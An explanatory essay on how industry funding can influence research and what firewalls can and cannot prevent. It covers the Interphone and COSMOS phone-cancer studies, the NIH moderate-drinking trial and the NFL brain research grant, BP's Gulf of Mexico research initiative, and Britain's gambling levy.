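In the first combined results, regular phone users (people who had made at least one call a week for six months) seemed to have fewer gliomas than everyone else. Their odds ratio was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.94), where 1 means no difference. Neither side in the later argument thought phones were likely to protect people from brain tumours. A better explanation is that phone users were more willing to be interviewed, which made phone use look more common among healthy people than it was.

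People who had started using a phone ten or more years earlier had no increase in risk. But among the tenth of users who reported the most time on the phone, at least 1,640 hours in total (about half an hour a day for ten years), the odds ratio for glioma was 1.40 (1.03 to 1.89). Some people in this group reported implausible amounts, such as 12 hours or more every day, and the odds ratio did not rise with use across the nine lighter-using groups.

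The researchers had tried to measure these errors. Wild (2011), in *IARC Report to the Union for International Cancer Control*, describes how they compared people's answers with operators' records. Patients overestimated their phone use more the further back they had to remember, while healthy people did not. This difference could make phones look more dangerous than they are. Bias from who agreed to take part worked in the opposite direction. The researchers could not measure either error precisely enough to say whether the extra risk among the heaviest users was real.

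Interphone's patients were diagnosed between 2000 and 2004, but the combined results did not appear until May 2010. Microwave News' *Interphone Points to Long-Term Brain Tumor Risks; Interpretation Under Dispute* (2010) attributes the delay to a four-year stalemate among the researchers. Several countries had published their own results in the meantime, but only the combined data included many heavy users.

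The researchers continued to disagree after publication. Elisabeth Cardis, who led the study, told Microwave News that in her opinion "the results show a real effect". Siegal Sadetzki, who led the Israeli team, thought the data too weak to prove cause but strong enough to justify precautions. But Joachim Schüz, who had led the German team, was "very confident" that faulty memories had affected the study. The Karolinska Institute, where Maria Feychting led the Swedish team, announced that using a phone for more than ten years showed no increased risk. The Institute of Cancer Research opened its press release by saying that the study had shown no link.

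Funding does not obviously explain which side each researcher took, because the union's money supported the whole international study. The British leaders, whose teams had extra industry money, were among the most reassured. But companies had also paid researchers directly in Canada, where Jack Siemiatycki of the University of Montreal said his view of the risk had moved from "implausible to something higher". These are only a few people, and IARC does not identify which Canadian team received the direct payments.

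The industry's response was fairly restrained. The phone makers' press release, *Biggest Study Ever Reports on Mobiles and Brain Cancer* (PR Newswire), quoted the paper's conclusion, including the suggestion of increased risk among the heaviest users. It also quoted IARC's director, Christopher Wild, who said that the question deserved further investigation. Michael Milligan, secretary general of the Mobile Manufacturers Forum, emphasised the size of the project. A company that pays for research through a firewall can still benefit from the study's prestige without misquoting anything.

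### What the firewall could and could not prevent

The best evidence that the firewall worked is that the study published a result the companies would not have wanted. The finding about the heaviest users was in the paper's summary, where journalists would read it. A year later IARC classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", relying largely on case-control studies, including Interphone. If the companies had controlled the analysis, they would have had a strong reason to remove the finding, and they could have justified removing it because some participants' answers were plainly wrong.

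The same rules may have made the delay harder to end. A group of 21 scientists made all decisions collectively, and the published provisions set no deadline. A company could not hold up the paper, but nobody outside the group had clear authority to speed it up. The delay could have helped phone companies whether or not they caused it, because they spent those years selling phones without having to answer questions about the heaviest users. But it also left them without the mostly reassuring results.

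A firewall rule could, for example, have required the group to publish the figures with two signed interpretations if its members had not agreed within a year of finishing the analysis. Another remedy is a separate commentary like those of the Health Effects Institute. Either would have told readers more than a single compromise text. According to Microwave News, the paper did not discuss an alternative analysis that compared heavy users with light users instead of non-users and found higher risks. Cardis considered those results important.

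The study's design had weaknesses that better funding rules would not have fixed. Even if governments had paid the whole €19.2 million, the researchers would still have asked people with brain tumours to remember phone calls from years before, and healthy people who did not own a phone would still have had little reason to take part. Most participants were also light users by later standards, with a median lifetime phone use of about 100 hours. A study of such people could miss a risk that affects only heavy users or takes decades to appear.

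### COSMOS

COSMOS was designed to avoid the problem of memory. It is a *cohort study*, in which researchers record what healthy people do and then wait to see who falls ill. Between 2007 and 2012, its researchers recruited adults in Britain, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden, asked about their phone use, and later checked national cancer registers. They also obtained call records from operators for some participants and used them to correct the estimates of phone use for all participants.

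*Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) describes several routes for company money. In Sweden, the operators TeliaSonera and Telenor and the equipment maker Ericsson paid VINNOVA, a government agency that funds innovation. VINNOVA passed the money to the researchers for part of the data collection, under agreements that guaranteed their scientific independence. In Finland, Nokia and two operators contributed through another public agency, and a hospital district served as a firewall between the researchers and the Mobile Manufacturers Forum, which gave a grant. In Britain, the Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research programme (MTHR) paid for the first five years. Public bodies funded the Danish and Dutch parts.

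The Swedish companies' payments ended in 2012, long before the researchers had any tumour results to publish, so by 2024 they had no current grant to withdraw. Ending company payments early is a useful protection that doesn't have to be written into a firewall, but it works only if someone else pays for the later years, as public funders did in Britain and Sweden.

The researchers also depended on the companies for call records and lists of subscribers to invite. A funding firewall cannot make an operator share its data. The operators did cooperate, and the researchers thanked them for it, but operators might not cooperate with a future study.

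The first tumour results covered 264,574 people. The researchers followed half of them for more than seven years. During follow-up, 149 people developed gliomas. The risk did not rise with time on the phone. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people fall ill, was 1.00 (0.98 to 1.02) for each additional 100 hours. It was 0.97 (0.62 to 1.52) for people who had used a phone for 15 years or more before they joined.

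Among the heaviest tenth of users, the ratio was 1.07, but the interval of 0.62 to 1.86 includes Interphone's 1.40, so this comparison alone does not rule out the earlier finding. Feychting and colleagues have a stronger argument based on total hours of use. Interphone's heaviest users had overstated their phone time more than fourfold, so their 1,640 hours may really have been about 400. A quarter of the people in COSMOS had at least 1,062 hours after correction, and they had no more gliomas than lighter users. A recent simulation also showed that recall errors could produce Interphone's pattern even if phones were harmless.

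Moskowitz and colleagues called COSMOS methodologically flawed in a 2024 letter to the journal, and Feychting and colleagues replied. One fair objection is that the study compared heavy users with the lighter-using half of the cohort, many of whom also used phones regularly, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

Feychting and Schüz had both been on the reassuring side of the Interphone dispute, while Cardis and Sadetzki did not co-write the COSMOS paper. That does not make the findings wrong, and the researchers had settled much of the analysis in advance. But a firewall keeps companies out without ensuring that scientists who disagree with each other take part. The Health Effects Institute brought in such scientists for its reanalysis.

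### The evidence on phones and cancer in 2026

Studies of people now give fairly clear evidence that mobile phones do not cause brain tumours. In *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (2024), Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues reviewed 63 articles for the World Health Organization and concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phone use likely does not increase the risk. Elwood and Karipidis (2026) write in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* that "moderate" is the highest grade observational studies can get under the grading system. They add that gliomas became slightly less common in New Zealand between 1995 and 2020, while phones became almost universal.

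Animal experiments are less reassuring. Another review for the World Health Organization, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (2025), found with high certainty that exposure increased gliomas and a type of heart tumour in male rats. Elwood and Karipidis report heavy criticism of the review's methods, though they worked on the human review and so are not neutral. Microwave News (2026) reported that in January 2026 a Japanese team that had partly repeated the main American rat study found no reproducible effect on cancer.

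IARC's 2011 "possibly carcinogenic" classification still stood at the end of 2025. The agency's advisers have recommended a new evaluation in the later part of the 2025–2029 period, according to EMF-Portal, a research database. The World Health Organization had not finished its overall assessment by July 2026. In September, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., opened a separate inquiry. IFLScience doubted that it would add much to existing research in *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026).

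## Influence before and around the grant: alcohol and football money at the US National Institutes of Health

Interphone's firewall covered what the phone companies could do after they had agreed to pay. In two American cases, the pressure came at other times. Alcohol companies discussed a trial of moderate drinking with its future leader before anyone could apply to run it, and the National Football League (NFL) objected to a researcher after he had won a grant. Both cases test the premise that funder influence passes through decisions that can be listed, because a private call before a competition and a complaint after it are not funding decisions.

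### A charity that may ask for money

The alcohol and football money both went through the same charity, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency, with 27 institutes and centres. Congress provided for the Foundation in the *National Institutes of Health Amendments of 1990*, originally naming it the National Foundation for Biomedical Research. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment and duties of Foundation* (2022), it is a nonprofit corporation outside the government and may solicit and accept gifts. NIH staff may not solicit them. A company that wants to support NIH research can therefore deal with the Foundation's fundraisers, without the officials who award grants having to ask it for support.

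An NIH institute that wants private money submits a Request for Collaboration, which describes the project and names possible donors. A joint steering committee of NIH and the Foundation considers the request. If the project goes ahead under NIH's management, the Foundation raises the money from donors, and NIH runs the competition and picks the researchers. Together, they do the work of a funding intermediary.

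### Planning a trial with the companies that would pay for it

In the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) trial, researchers planned to randomly assign 7,800 people to one drink a day or none, and to count how many in each group developed heart disease or diabetes. Many older studies found less heart disease among light drinkers than among non-drinkers, but some of the non-drinkers had given up alcohol, perhaps because they were already ill. Studies that correct for this find less benefit or none, as Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge note in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2020). Random assignment would have avoided this bias.

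Five companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) pledged about $68 million through the Foundation. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the part of NIH responsible for the trial, committed $20 million over ten years. Both figures come from *Range of Issues Considered at 116th ACD Meeting*, in which McManus (2018) reported the trial's end in NIH's staff newsletter. Press reports usually put the total cost at $100 million, but by either account the industry was paying for most of the trial.

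The companies' involvement began long before the pledges. Mitchell and her co-authors analysed e-mails from June 2013 to February 2015, which NIH had published with its review of the affair. Two university researchers started the contact by approaching Diageo in 2013. Diageo brought in spirits trade associations, and the International Center for Alcohol Policies, a group sponsored by alcohol producers, then gathered questions from other companies. Officials from the alcohol institute took part, and the contacts included conference calls, presentations, meals and drinks.

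The companies asked about almost every part of the design, including the sample size, the types of drink, how the researchers would monitor safety and how they would announce unwelcome results. One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile. Carlsberg suggested trial centres in Russia, China and Denmark, according to Rabin's New York Times report on the e-mails, *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking*. The trial got a site in Copenhagen but none in Russia or China.

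In a call in December 2014, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the researchers intended to publish negative or mixed results. Kenneth Mukamal, the Harvard scientist who went on to lead the trial, said yes and added that the trial was not enrolling people at high risk of breast cancer. There is an ethical reason to exclude them, since alcohol is especially likely to harm them. But the exclusion would also have made a rise in breast cancer harder to detect, and Mukamal was offering it as reassurance to a possible donor.

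Mitchell and colleagues conclude that companies, officials and researchers "coproduced" a biased design. The e-mails show that the companies tried to influence the trial. They are weaker evidence that any particular request changed it, and there may have been other reasons to include a centre in Copenhagen. But the companies may not have needed to change much. The researchers and officials wanted $68 million from alcohol companies and knew what sort of trial those companies would fund, so they could build in the companies' preferences before the companies expressed any.

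Some officials apparently knew that they were breaking the rules. In *Outrage of the Month*, an article for the campaign group Public Citizen, Carome (2018) quotes one official who warned a colleague that presenting the trial to industry could count as soliciting a gift, "which we absolutely cannot do". In another e-mail, from June 2013, the sender advised against telling a senior official where the money might come from. The Foundation, the only body legally allowed to ask for the money, did not know that others had already been asking for it. According to the review, as quoted by MDedge in *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies*, the institute's senior staff seem to have deliberately hidden these efforts from the Foundation.

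There was then little real competition for the grant. NIH (2018), in its response to the review, describes how two or three scientists who later led the trial gave advice on the text of the funding call while officials were writing it. The institute never presented the call at an open meeting of its advisory council, where a rival might have heard of it. Peer reviewers warned that industry involvement could bias the findings, but Scientific American reports that a senior institute staff member advised Mukamal's team to ignore those comments.

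The effects were on the choice of questions, the choice of researchers and the design, which are all among the six decisions through which a payer can influence research, so the premise holds in that sense. But the assumption that an institution makes those decisions at the stage its procedures specify fails, because NIH had very little left to decide by the time it formally invited proposals.

### How the trial could miss harm

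Even one drink a day is linked to a slightly higher risk of breast cancer, but MACH would probably have missed an increase that small. Suppose each group had included 2,000 women and 40 of the non-drinkers had developed breast cancer during the trial. If a daily drink raised the risk by a tenth, the expected number among the drinkers would be 44. Chance alone would produce a gap of nine cases or more about a third of the time, so four extra cases would have been indistinguishable from chance. Cancers also grow slowly, so some of those that alcohol caused would have appeared only after the trial ended.

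The trial's main outcome combined several kinds of heart trouble into one count but left out heart failure, which alcohol can cause. Outside experts whom NIH consulted concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms".

It would be unfair to condemn a trial just for being too small to detect every harm. Many trials aim to measure a benefit, and one large enough to settle the question of breast cancer would have cost far more. Mukamal's team disclosed this limitation to the scientists who assessed its grant application, telling them in 2016 that the study was "not powered to identify negative health effects".

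The team had told the industry something different in February 2015, when Mukamal and institute staff edited an e-mail to an industry group so that it promised, as one important finding, evidence that moderate drinking is safe. They added that this would help to answer the World Health Organization's position that no level of alcohol is safe. The two statements are very hard to reconcile, because a trial that cannot detect harm cannot show safety, and they are better evidence of bias than the sample size is.

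The companies stood to gain from almost any likely result. A benefit to the heart would have helped them most, but if the trial had found neither benefit nor harm, they could still have presented one drink a day as safe. A business plan that the institute's staff drew up in June 2013 pointed out that once the data were published, companies could use them to support whatever claims they chose.

### What the review found

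The New York Times reported the industry's funding in July 2017 and the solicitation in March 2018. NIH's director, Francis Collins, then ordered two reviews. NIH says that concerns among its leaders and those of the Foundation also prompted the reviews. Enrolment had begun in February 2018, and the trial had 105 participants when NIH suspended enrolment on 10 May.

One review came from NIH's Office of Management Assessment, which found that a small number of the institute's employees had broken the rules on gifts and got round the procedures for fair competition. NIH had not published that report when Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2020. The other came from a working group of Collins's advisory committee, under his deputy, Lawrence Tabak. It found that:

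- the early and frequent contact with industry cast doubt on the impartiality of the planning;
- staff had given the future lead researcher an advantage over other applicants and had in effect steered the money to him;
- these problems, together with the doubts about detecting harm, undermined the credibility of anything the trial might find.

On 15 June 2018, Collins accepted the recommendation to end the trial. By then the trial had used $4 million of the institute's money and, according to Healio (2018), $11.8 million of the private donations. Anheuser-Busch InBev had stopped funding the trial six days earlier.

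Mukamal told the New York Times in 2017 that he had no contact with the alcohol industry while planning the trial. The working group's documents contradict him. After the review, he and his colleagues said that they stood "fully and forcefully" behind the trial's scientific integrity. Carome objected that NIH had investigated itself. Collins chose the working group, his deputy led it, and the management office reported to him. Carome wanted the health department's inspector general to find out, among other things, whether anyone in the director's own office had known. His objection is reasonable, although the review was hardly a whitewash, since it ended a $100 million trial and published embarrassing e-mails.

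In the self-investigation, the working group looked least closely at a more important matter, the institute's cuts to funding for some kinds of research relevant to alcohol policy. It noted the cuts but observed that research portfolios often change over time. Williams, in *NIH Turned Down Investigators Who Provoked Ire from Alcohol Industry*, relays a STAT News report that the institute's director had assured an alcohol executive by e-mail that he would not fund a type of study that had earlier linked alcohol advertising to teenage drinking. STAT News connected this to the rejection of a grant application, though applications fail for many reasons. If the connection is real, the companies' money affected research they were not paying for, and inspecting MACH would not have revealed this. Movendi, an advocacy group, summarises a later journal article which concluded that the institute's leaders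 had stayed in contact with the industry and had at times criticised public health researchers to it.

Stopping the trial has left the scientific question open. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* describes a later review of moderate drinking in which no conclusion reached a high level of certainty. High certainty was never likely without a randomised trial. NIH may well have been right that nobody would have believed MACH's results, but the affair has probably made it harder to find funding for a better trial.

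### The football league and the Boston award

The NFL's dispute with NIH happened in the same years. In 2012, soon after the suicide of the linebacker Junior Seau, the league pledged $30 million to NIH for brain research. According to HuffPost, the league called the gift "unrestricted" and the largest in its 92-year history.

NIH later awarded Robert Stern $16 million for a major study of chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Stern, a neuroscientist at Boston University, had criticised the NFL's handling of concussion. In 2015 the league backed out of paying for the study. That December, ESPN's *Outside the Lines* reported that the league had objected to Stern. *Congressional reps can NFL veto funding NIH brain research* (Office of Rep. DeGette, 2016) reports that a league spokesman called the story inaccurate and said that NIH controlled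 all funding decisions.

After an investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in May 2016 that the league had improperly tried to influence grant selection. According to their account, quoted by Black Press USA, the league had tried to use its gift as leverage "to steer funding away from one of its critics". Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the research agreement clearly gave the league no say in selection and that the episode was part of a long pattern of attempts to influence the science of head injuries. The league rejected the allegations and said it had raised concerns about the study.

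Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican leaders saw the matter differently. In September 2016 they asked the health department's inspector general to look into NIH's own handling of funding decisions, including its coordination with the league and the Foundation. Knowledge Ecology International's *500+ Pages of Documents on NFL Attempts to Influence NIH Funding* describes that request and the e-mails between the three organisations that the group obtained under freedom of information law.

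The league may have had a legitimate concern. A scientist who has publicly criticised an organisation may be too ready to find that it did harm, and a funder sometimes knows of a conflict that reviewers have missed. But assessing such conflicts is the reviewers' job, and the funder is least able to judge them fairly. The Health Effects Institute addressed a similar concern by including critics alongside other experts on its reanalysis panel.

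Sources also disagree about what power the league had. The Scientist's *Most of NFL Brain Trauma Research Donation to NIH to Go Unspent* states that the league could veto grants made from its donation, while Pallone understood the agreement to rule out any role in selection. The difference may have been small in practice. Even if the agreement gives it no role in selection, a funder that can decline to pay for a particular award can veto the use of its own money, though it cannot block the research if someone else will pay. NIH stood by its choice of Stern and had to look for other funds to cover much of the grant.

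The partnership never recovered, and in July 2017 NIH confirmed that it would end on 31 August with no plans for the remaining money. WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership for Concussion Research With $16M Unspent* (2017) puts that money at $16 million, more than half of the pledge. HuffPost described it as unpaid, not just unspent. If HuffPost was right, the league had kept control of over half of its "unrestricted" gift for five years and could have withheld it in response to any award made in that time.

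### Rules that would have caught each case

| | Drinking trial | Brain research |
|---|---|---|
| When the payer had its say | Before NIH invited proposals | After NIH chose the researcher |
| What the payer could affect | The question, the design and the choice of leader | Whether its own money paid for the award |
| What NIH did | Stopped the trial after outside exposure | Kept the award and sought other money |
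| Rules that would have helped | Open drafting of the call, a record of all contact with donors, no donor for a single named trial | Full payment before selection, no comments from payers on applicants |

NIH did better with the football league, I suspect mainly because the league objected after the selection, when NIH already had a winner to defend. Officials could see what the funder wanted and refuse it. In the drinking trial, only a small group knew there was anything to refuse.

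Most of the changes in NIH's December 2018 response address the drinking trial. Institutes must present planned funding calls at a public session, and outside scientists should no longer help write them. Staff who want the Foundation's help must describe any earlier e-mails, calls or meetings with possible donors, including any discussion of scientific goals or data. NIH also began keeping a central record of partnerships that an institute had declined for non-scientific reasons, so that a company could not take a rejected offer to another institute. Each institute had to review its partnerships from the previous two years.

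Open drafting is probably the most useful of these changes, because rival scientists have a reason to notice a funding call that seems to fit one applicant. The questions about earlier contact are a weaker safeguard, because the staff who answer them are the people who had the contact, and in the drinking trial such staff hid it from their colleagues, though a false answer on a signed form is easier to punish than silence.

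Another weakness of the revised scoring sheet is that conflicts of interest count for only one point in ten. A proposed partnership gets one point for each criterion it meets, such as a clear budget or a fit with NIH's mission. It gets one for having no conflicts of interest or an adequate plan to manage them, but nothing on the sheet rules out a partnership that fails this criterion. Staff must also still list private funders who "might have an interest in this project", which for a trial of moderate drinking would include brewers and distillers.

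None of the listed changes would have done much to limit the league's influence. They do not require a donor to hand over the full amount before NIH chooses a researcher, or stop it from withdrawing when it dislikes the choice. Such a rule would probably put off some donors, but without one, donors can still threaten to end their funding, however carefully NIH runs the competition.

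## The payer's power to stop paying, and levies that remove it

The people who choose the research usually depend on the payer for next year's money, although the argument for intermediaries assumes that they do not. The mobile phone trade association CTIA at first paid the American cellphone programme month by month, and more than half of the football league's "unrestricted" pledge to NIH went unspent. A payer can give up the power to stop paying by committing the money in advance, as BP did after its 2010 oil spill. A government can remove that power by law, as Britain did with gambling companies in 2025.

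### What an unwelcome finding costs

Suppose an intermediary has a chance *p* of getting its funding renewed if nothing upsets the payer, and a lower chance *q* if it publishes an unwelcome finding. If the next funding period is worth *B*, publishing the finding costs the intermediary (*p* − *q*) × *B* on average. The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected cost of the finding |
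|---|---|---|
| One payer | (0.9 − 0.5) × $25 million | $10 million |
| Two equal payers, of whom only one reacts | (0.9 − 0.5) × $12.5 million | $5 million |
| Whole sum committed in advance | (1 − 1) × $25 million | Nothing |

The intermediary has to guess *q*, so a payer that would never have withdrawn can still make the staff cautious. The two-payer figure depends on the second payer not minding the finding. The cost goes back up to $10 million if both payers dislike it, and may fall below $5 million if the second payer welcomes it.

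The model leaves out reputation, which often gives an intermediary a reason to publish. An intermediary that hides a result may lose the trust of scientists, and it would then be of little use to the payer too. If the staff expect the lost trust and later grants to be worth more than $10 million to them, they do better to publish.

The model also leaves out the staff's own careers. A manager who hopes to work for the industry afterwards has a reason to please it even if the intermediary's budget is secure. The model also starts from a finding that already exists, although the easiest way to avoid an unwelcome finding is not to fund the study that might produce it. Committing money in advance removes the financial reason for doing this, but only until the staff start thinking about the next commitment.

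### BP's promise of $500 million

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil poured from a BP well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days before engineers capped it. On 24 May, while the oil was still flowing, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research into the effects of the spill and better ways of dealing with spilled oil. The programme became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, or GoMRI. According to *From Disaster to Understanding* (2021), an insiders' history, GoMRI started with a phone call from BP's chief scientist to Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, who became chair of the research board.

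BP's funding averaged $50 million a year, while the US government normally provided less than $10 million a year for Gulf research, according to *Oil-spill research funds begin to flow* (Schrope, 2011). Scientists in the region therefore had a lot to lose if BP stopped paying.

The first dispute was over who would choose the projects. BP had picked a panel of six scientists. The environmental group NRDC objected in *BP Is Poised to Obstruct or Buy Scientific Research in the Gulf* that a panel BP chose could not guarantee independence, and it wanted the money to go to the National Academy of Sciences. Its example was a panel that pays to count dead fish eggs but not to study how their loss would affect bluefin tuna over the long term.

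BP planned to invite proposals for the remaining $475 million within days. But on 16 June the White House announced that the company would consult state governors first (Mascarelli, *White House stalls oil-slick research*). The Los Angeles Times editorial *Don't spill gulf research funds* (2010) called the governors the least qualified people to distribute the money, because part of their job is to bring money into their own states.

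Months of silence followed, according to *BP Releases Long-Awaited Plan for $500 Million for Gulf Research* (Schenkman, 2010). At the end of September, BP announced a compromise under which it would appoint half of the board and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five Gulf states, would appoint the other half.

### What the master agreement left to BP

BP and the Alliance signed a master agreement on 14 March 2011 and later amended it several times. The details below come from the annotated version that GoMRI (2015) published for applicants.

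#### The board and the grants

Each side appointed ten of the board's twenty members. They had to be recognised researchers, and neither BP employees nor political appointees could serve. Each side could remove its own appointees at any time without giving a reason, and BP paid the members for their time. So BP could remove an appointee who displeased it, even though the programme's budget was safe. If the board could not reach consensus, it needed a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes on a full board. BP's ten appointees could not approve anything alone, but seven members from either side could block a decision.

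The board wrote the calls for proposals, but BP and the Alliance both had to approve the form and content of each call before the board could issue it. BP also had to agree to any change in the five research themes, which ranged from the movement of oil in the water to public health. *Introduction to the special issue* (Shepherd, Benoit and colleagues, 2016), an overview by board members and managers, describes BP's approval as a check that the calls complied with the agreement, but the agreement itself seems to allow more than that.

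BP had no say in the review or selection of proposals. Outside experts reviewed them under the National Science Foundation's procedures, and the board had "sole, independent authority" to choose the winners. Applicants had to certify that BP had not suggested the project or had any input into its scope or approach. Board members could not apply, though their universities could. Between 4 and 8 per cent of proposals succeeded in each round up to 2016, according to Shepherd and colleagues.

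#### The money

BP paid for research every quarter instead of handing over $500 million at the start. The payments were based on the researchers' forecasts, at a planned rate of $50 million a year with no adjustment for inflation.

The contract also let BP end the agreement and design a new process for distributing the rest of the money if nobody resolved a complaint to BP's satisfaction within 90 days. BP could raise a complaint if the board judged that the research was poor or slow, if the research strayed from the call for proposals, or if someone misused the funds.

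An unwelcome finding was not a ground for complaint, and the clause seems to assume that the remaining money would still go to research. This was much better protection than the American cellphone programme's escrow fund, which covered only money that CTIA had already deposited. In the model, *q* was very close to *p* but not quite equal, because BP judged whether a complaint had been resolved, and the board would have lost control of the money if BP had left.

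#### Data and publication

Universities owned their results and could publish them without BP's approval. If a draft used confidential information that researchers had requested from BP, they had to show it to the company 60 days before release, and BP could delete that information. BP could also ask for a delay of up to 60 days while a university applied for a patent, and the company had the first chance to negotiate a licence for any invention.

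Researchers had to put their data in a public database within a year of collecting it or on publication, whichever came first. This let outsiders check the work, an option many industry-funded programmes don't offer.

The firewall was weaker on early access to results. Universities had to disclose their results to BP promptly so that it could look for inventions worth patenting, and BP received annual research reports and could inspect research records. By contrast, the phone companies that funded Interphone could learn of its results no more than seven days before publication. BP was facing lawsuits over the spill, so early results would clearly have been useful to its lawyers. The negotiators apparently saw the problem, because BP promised not to use its rights to influence grantees who were also working on the government's official assessment of the damage.

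### Delay, subpoenas and the programme's record

Scientists' main complaint in the first year was that nothing was happening. Schrope reported that the board said almost nothing publicly for most of the eight months it spent planning the long-term grants, while researchers worried that they were losing data they could never collect again. In mid-2011 the board gave $1.5 million to 17 projects to keep sampling going. BP's money was secure during this period, but researchers could not use it until the politicians and the board decided how to distribute it.

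The worst clash between BP and scientists took place outside the programme. During the spill the US Coast Guard asked Richard Camilli and Christopher Reddy of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to measure how fast oil was escaping. Their work led to an estimate of 4.9 million barrels. Billions of dollars in fines could depend on that figure, and in December 2011 BP's lawyers subpoenaed the institution. A judge ordered Woods Hole to hand over most of what BP wanted, which came to more than 3,500 emails and other documents.

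The institution's leaders objected in Avery and Madin's *Statement on the Need to Protect the Scientific Deliberative Process* that BP already had everything it needed to check the findings, and that scientists who feared having to surrender private drafts and emails might not volunteer in the next emergency. BP had a fair claim to test evidence that could cost it so much, but the subpoena went well beyond data and methods. A researcher with a guaranteed grant could still have good reason to fear such a subpoena, so committing money in advance addresses only one way a company can pressure scientists.

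According to *From Disaster to Understanding*, GoMRI spent more than $410 million on research, including BP's first direct grants, and kept administrative costs to about a tenth of the total. Its researchers published more than 1,500 peer-reviewed papers. The history concludes that industry money can support research that is "immensely successful, independent, highly reputable". But people who ran the programme wrote it, and the number of papers is weak evidence of independence. A better test would be whether grantees found as much damage as government scientists did in the same marshes and fish. Shapiro's book *The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative* (2025) assesses the programme at greater length.

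There is some better evidence that the board used its freedom. BP had expected large groups of universities to do the research, with each group covering several themes. The board decided it also needed individual specialists and created separate grants for them.

The record on health research is harder to interpret. Only about 5 per cent of the funding from 2011 to 2016 went to public health, a subject that could have led to expensive claims against BP. The board funded no health projects in its first big round, and Colwell said nobody had submitted a fundable proposal. That is believable, because the original theme asked for work that combined results from the other four themes, and those results did not exist yet. The board reworded the theme in 2013. BP had also given NIH about $10 million for separate health studies. Nothing here shows that BP steered the board away from health, but BP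 did have to approve the call that attracted no fundable health proposals.

The National Academy of Sciences eventually received oil-spill money too. BP pleaded guilty to felony charges in November 2012, and its settlement included $350 million for the Academy, according to Mole's *BP to Pay $350 Million to Science*. Newswise's *GCOOS RA Members Appointed to Board Implementing Gulf Research Plan* says this money and other penalties from the spill were to create a $500 million fund, which the Academy would hold in an independent endowment and spend over 30 years. Once the money is in the endowment, BP can't withhold it, and BP never had a right to approve the calls for proposals. But this solution requires a criminal conviction, so an industry that has broken no law would have to pay in some other way.

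### Why Britain gave up on voluntary gambling donations

Until 2025, British gambling companies decided for themselves how much to give towards research, prevention and treatment. GambleAware, a national charity, used their donations to fund research and a treatment network.

*Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom*, a paper on research priorities, argued that no organisation should hold research money while "dependent on industry for its existence and future". Such dependence lets the industry threaten not to renew its funding. The paper proposed a compulsory levy of 1 per cent of the industry's earnings, which a body such as the Medical Research Council would distribute through open national calls.

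Others complained that the voluntary system paid for too little research. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review of British studies, found very few that tested treatments. It noted an argument that the lack of a levy had held the field back, and suggested that places with levies or earmarked gambling taxes, such as Australia, may have produced more research. This is still a hypothesis, and the review called for a proper international comparison.

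The best defence of the old system was that neither the donors nor the charity chose the research. In *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care-related contexts*, Forward, Bramley and colleagues declared that several of them had received GambleAware funding. They explained that the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, decided what research to fund and what questions to ask, with advice on what the government needed to know. GambleAware also maintained that the industry had no influence over its work, and supported the change to a levy.

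If this account is right, the voluntary system had a better firewall than many of its critics acknowledged. The regulator did not depend on donations, so it had less reason than the charity to avoid awkward questions. But the companies still controlled the size of the budget, and a firewall around the choice of projects could not stop them from giving less the next year.

The government also complained that some companies paid more than others. In the *Government response to the consultation* (2024), it called the industry's past contributions "crucial" but said that every licensed operator should now pay its fair share.

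### How the gambling levy works

The levy began in April 2025. The Gambling Commission collects it as a percentage of *gross gambling yield*, the money an operator keeps after paying out winnings but before covering its costs. GamCare's *The Statutory Levy* sets out the original proposal, under which online operators would pay 1 per cent, betting shops and casinos 0.4 per cent, and arcades, bingo halls and charity lotteries 0.1 per cent. The final regulations raised the rates to 1.1 per cent for most online operators and 0.5 per cent for betting shops and casinos, and set lower rates for some smaller sectors.

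Half of the levy money goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research, according to the Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, and a small part goes to the Gambling Commission. A programme board oversees the system, and a separate group coordinates the work across England, Scotland and Wales.

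An operator that dislikes a study still has to pay, and paying more gives it no say over the next one. UKRI also has less reason than GambleAware to worry about losing the gambling programme, because it distributes billions of pounds a year for other research.

#### The first year and a half

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Ian Murray (*Gambling*, 2026). The research share for 2025–26 was £22.1 million, according to the trade site Amusement Network (*UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy*). UKRI expects to spend an average of £20 million a year until 2030, with a possible extension.

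In May 2026 UKRI launched a research centre run by the universities of Glasgow, Sheffield and Swansea, and King's College London. The centre manages a research programme and coordinates 19 smaller partnerships, according to the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Gambling Harms Centre*. UKRI has also invited applications for individual research grants. The programme is too new to have produced many findings, so nobody can yet compare levy-funded studies with the ones GambleAware paid for.

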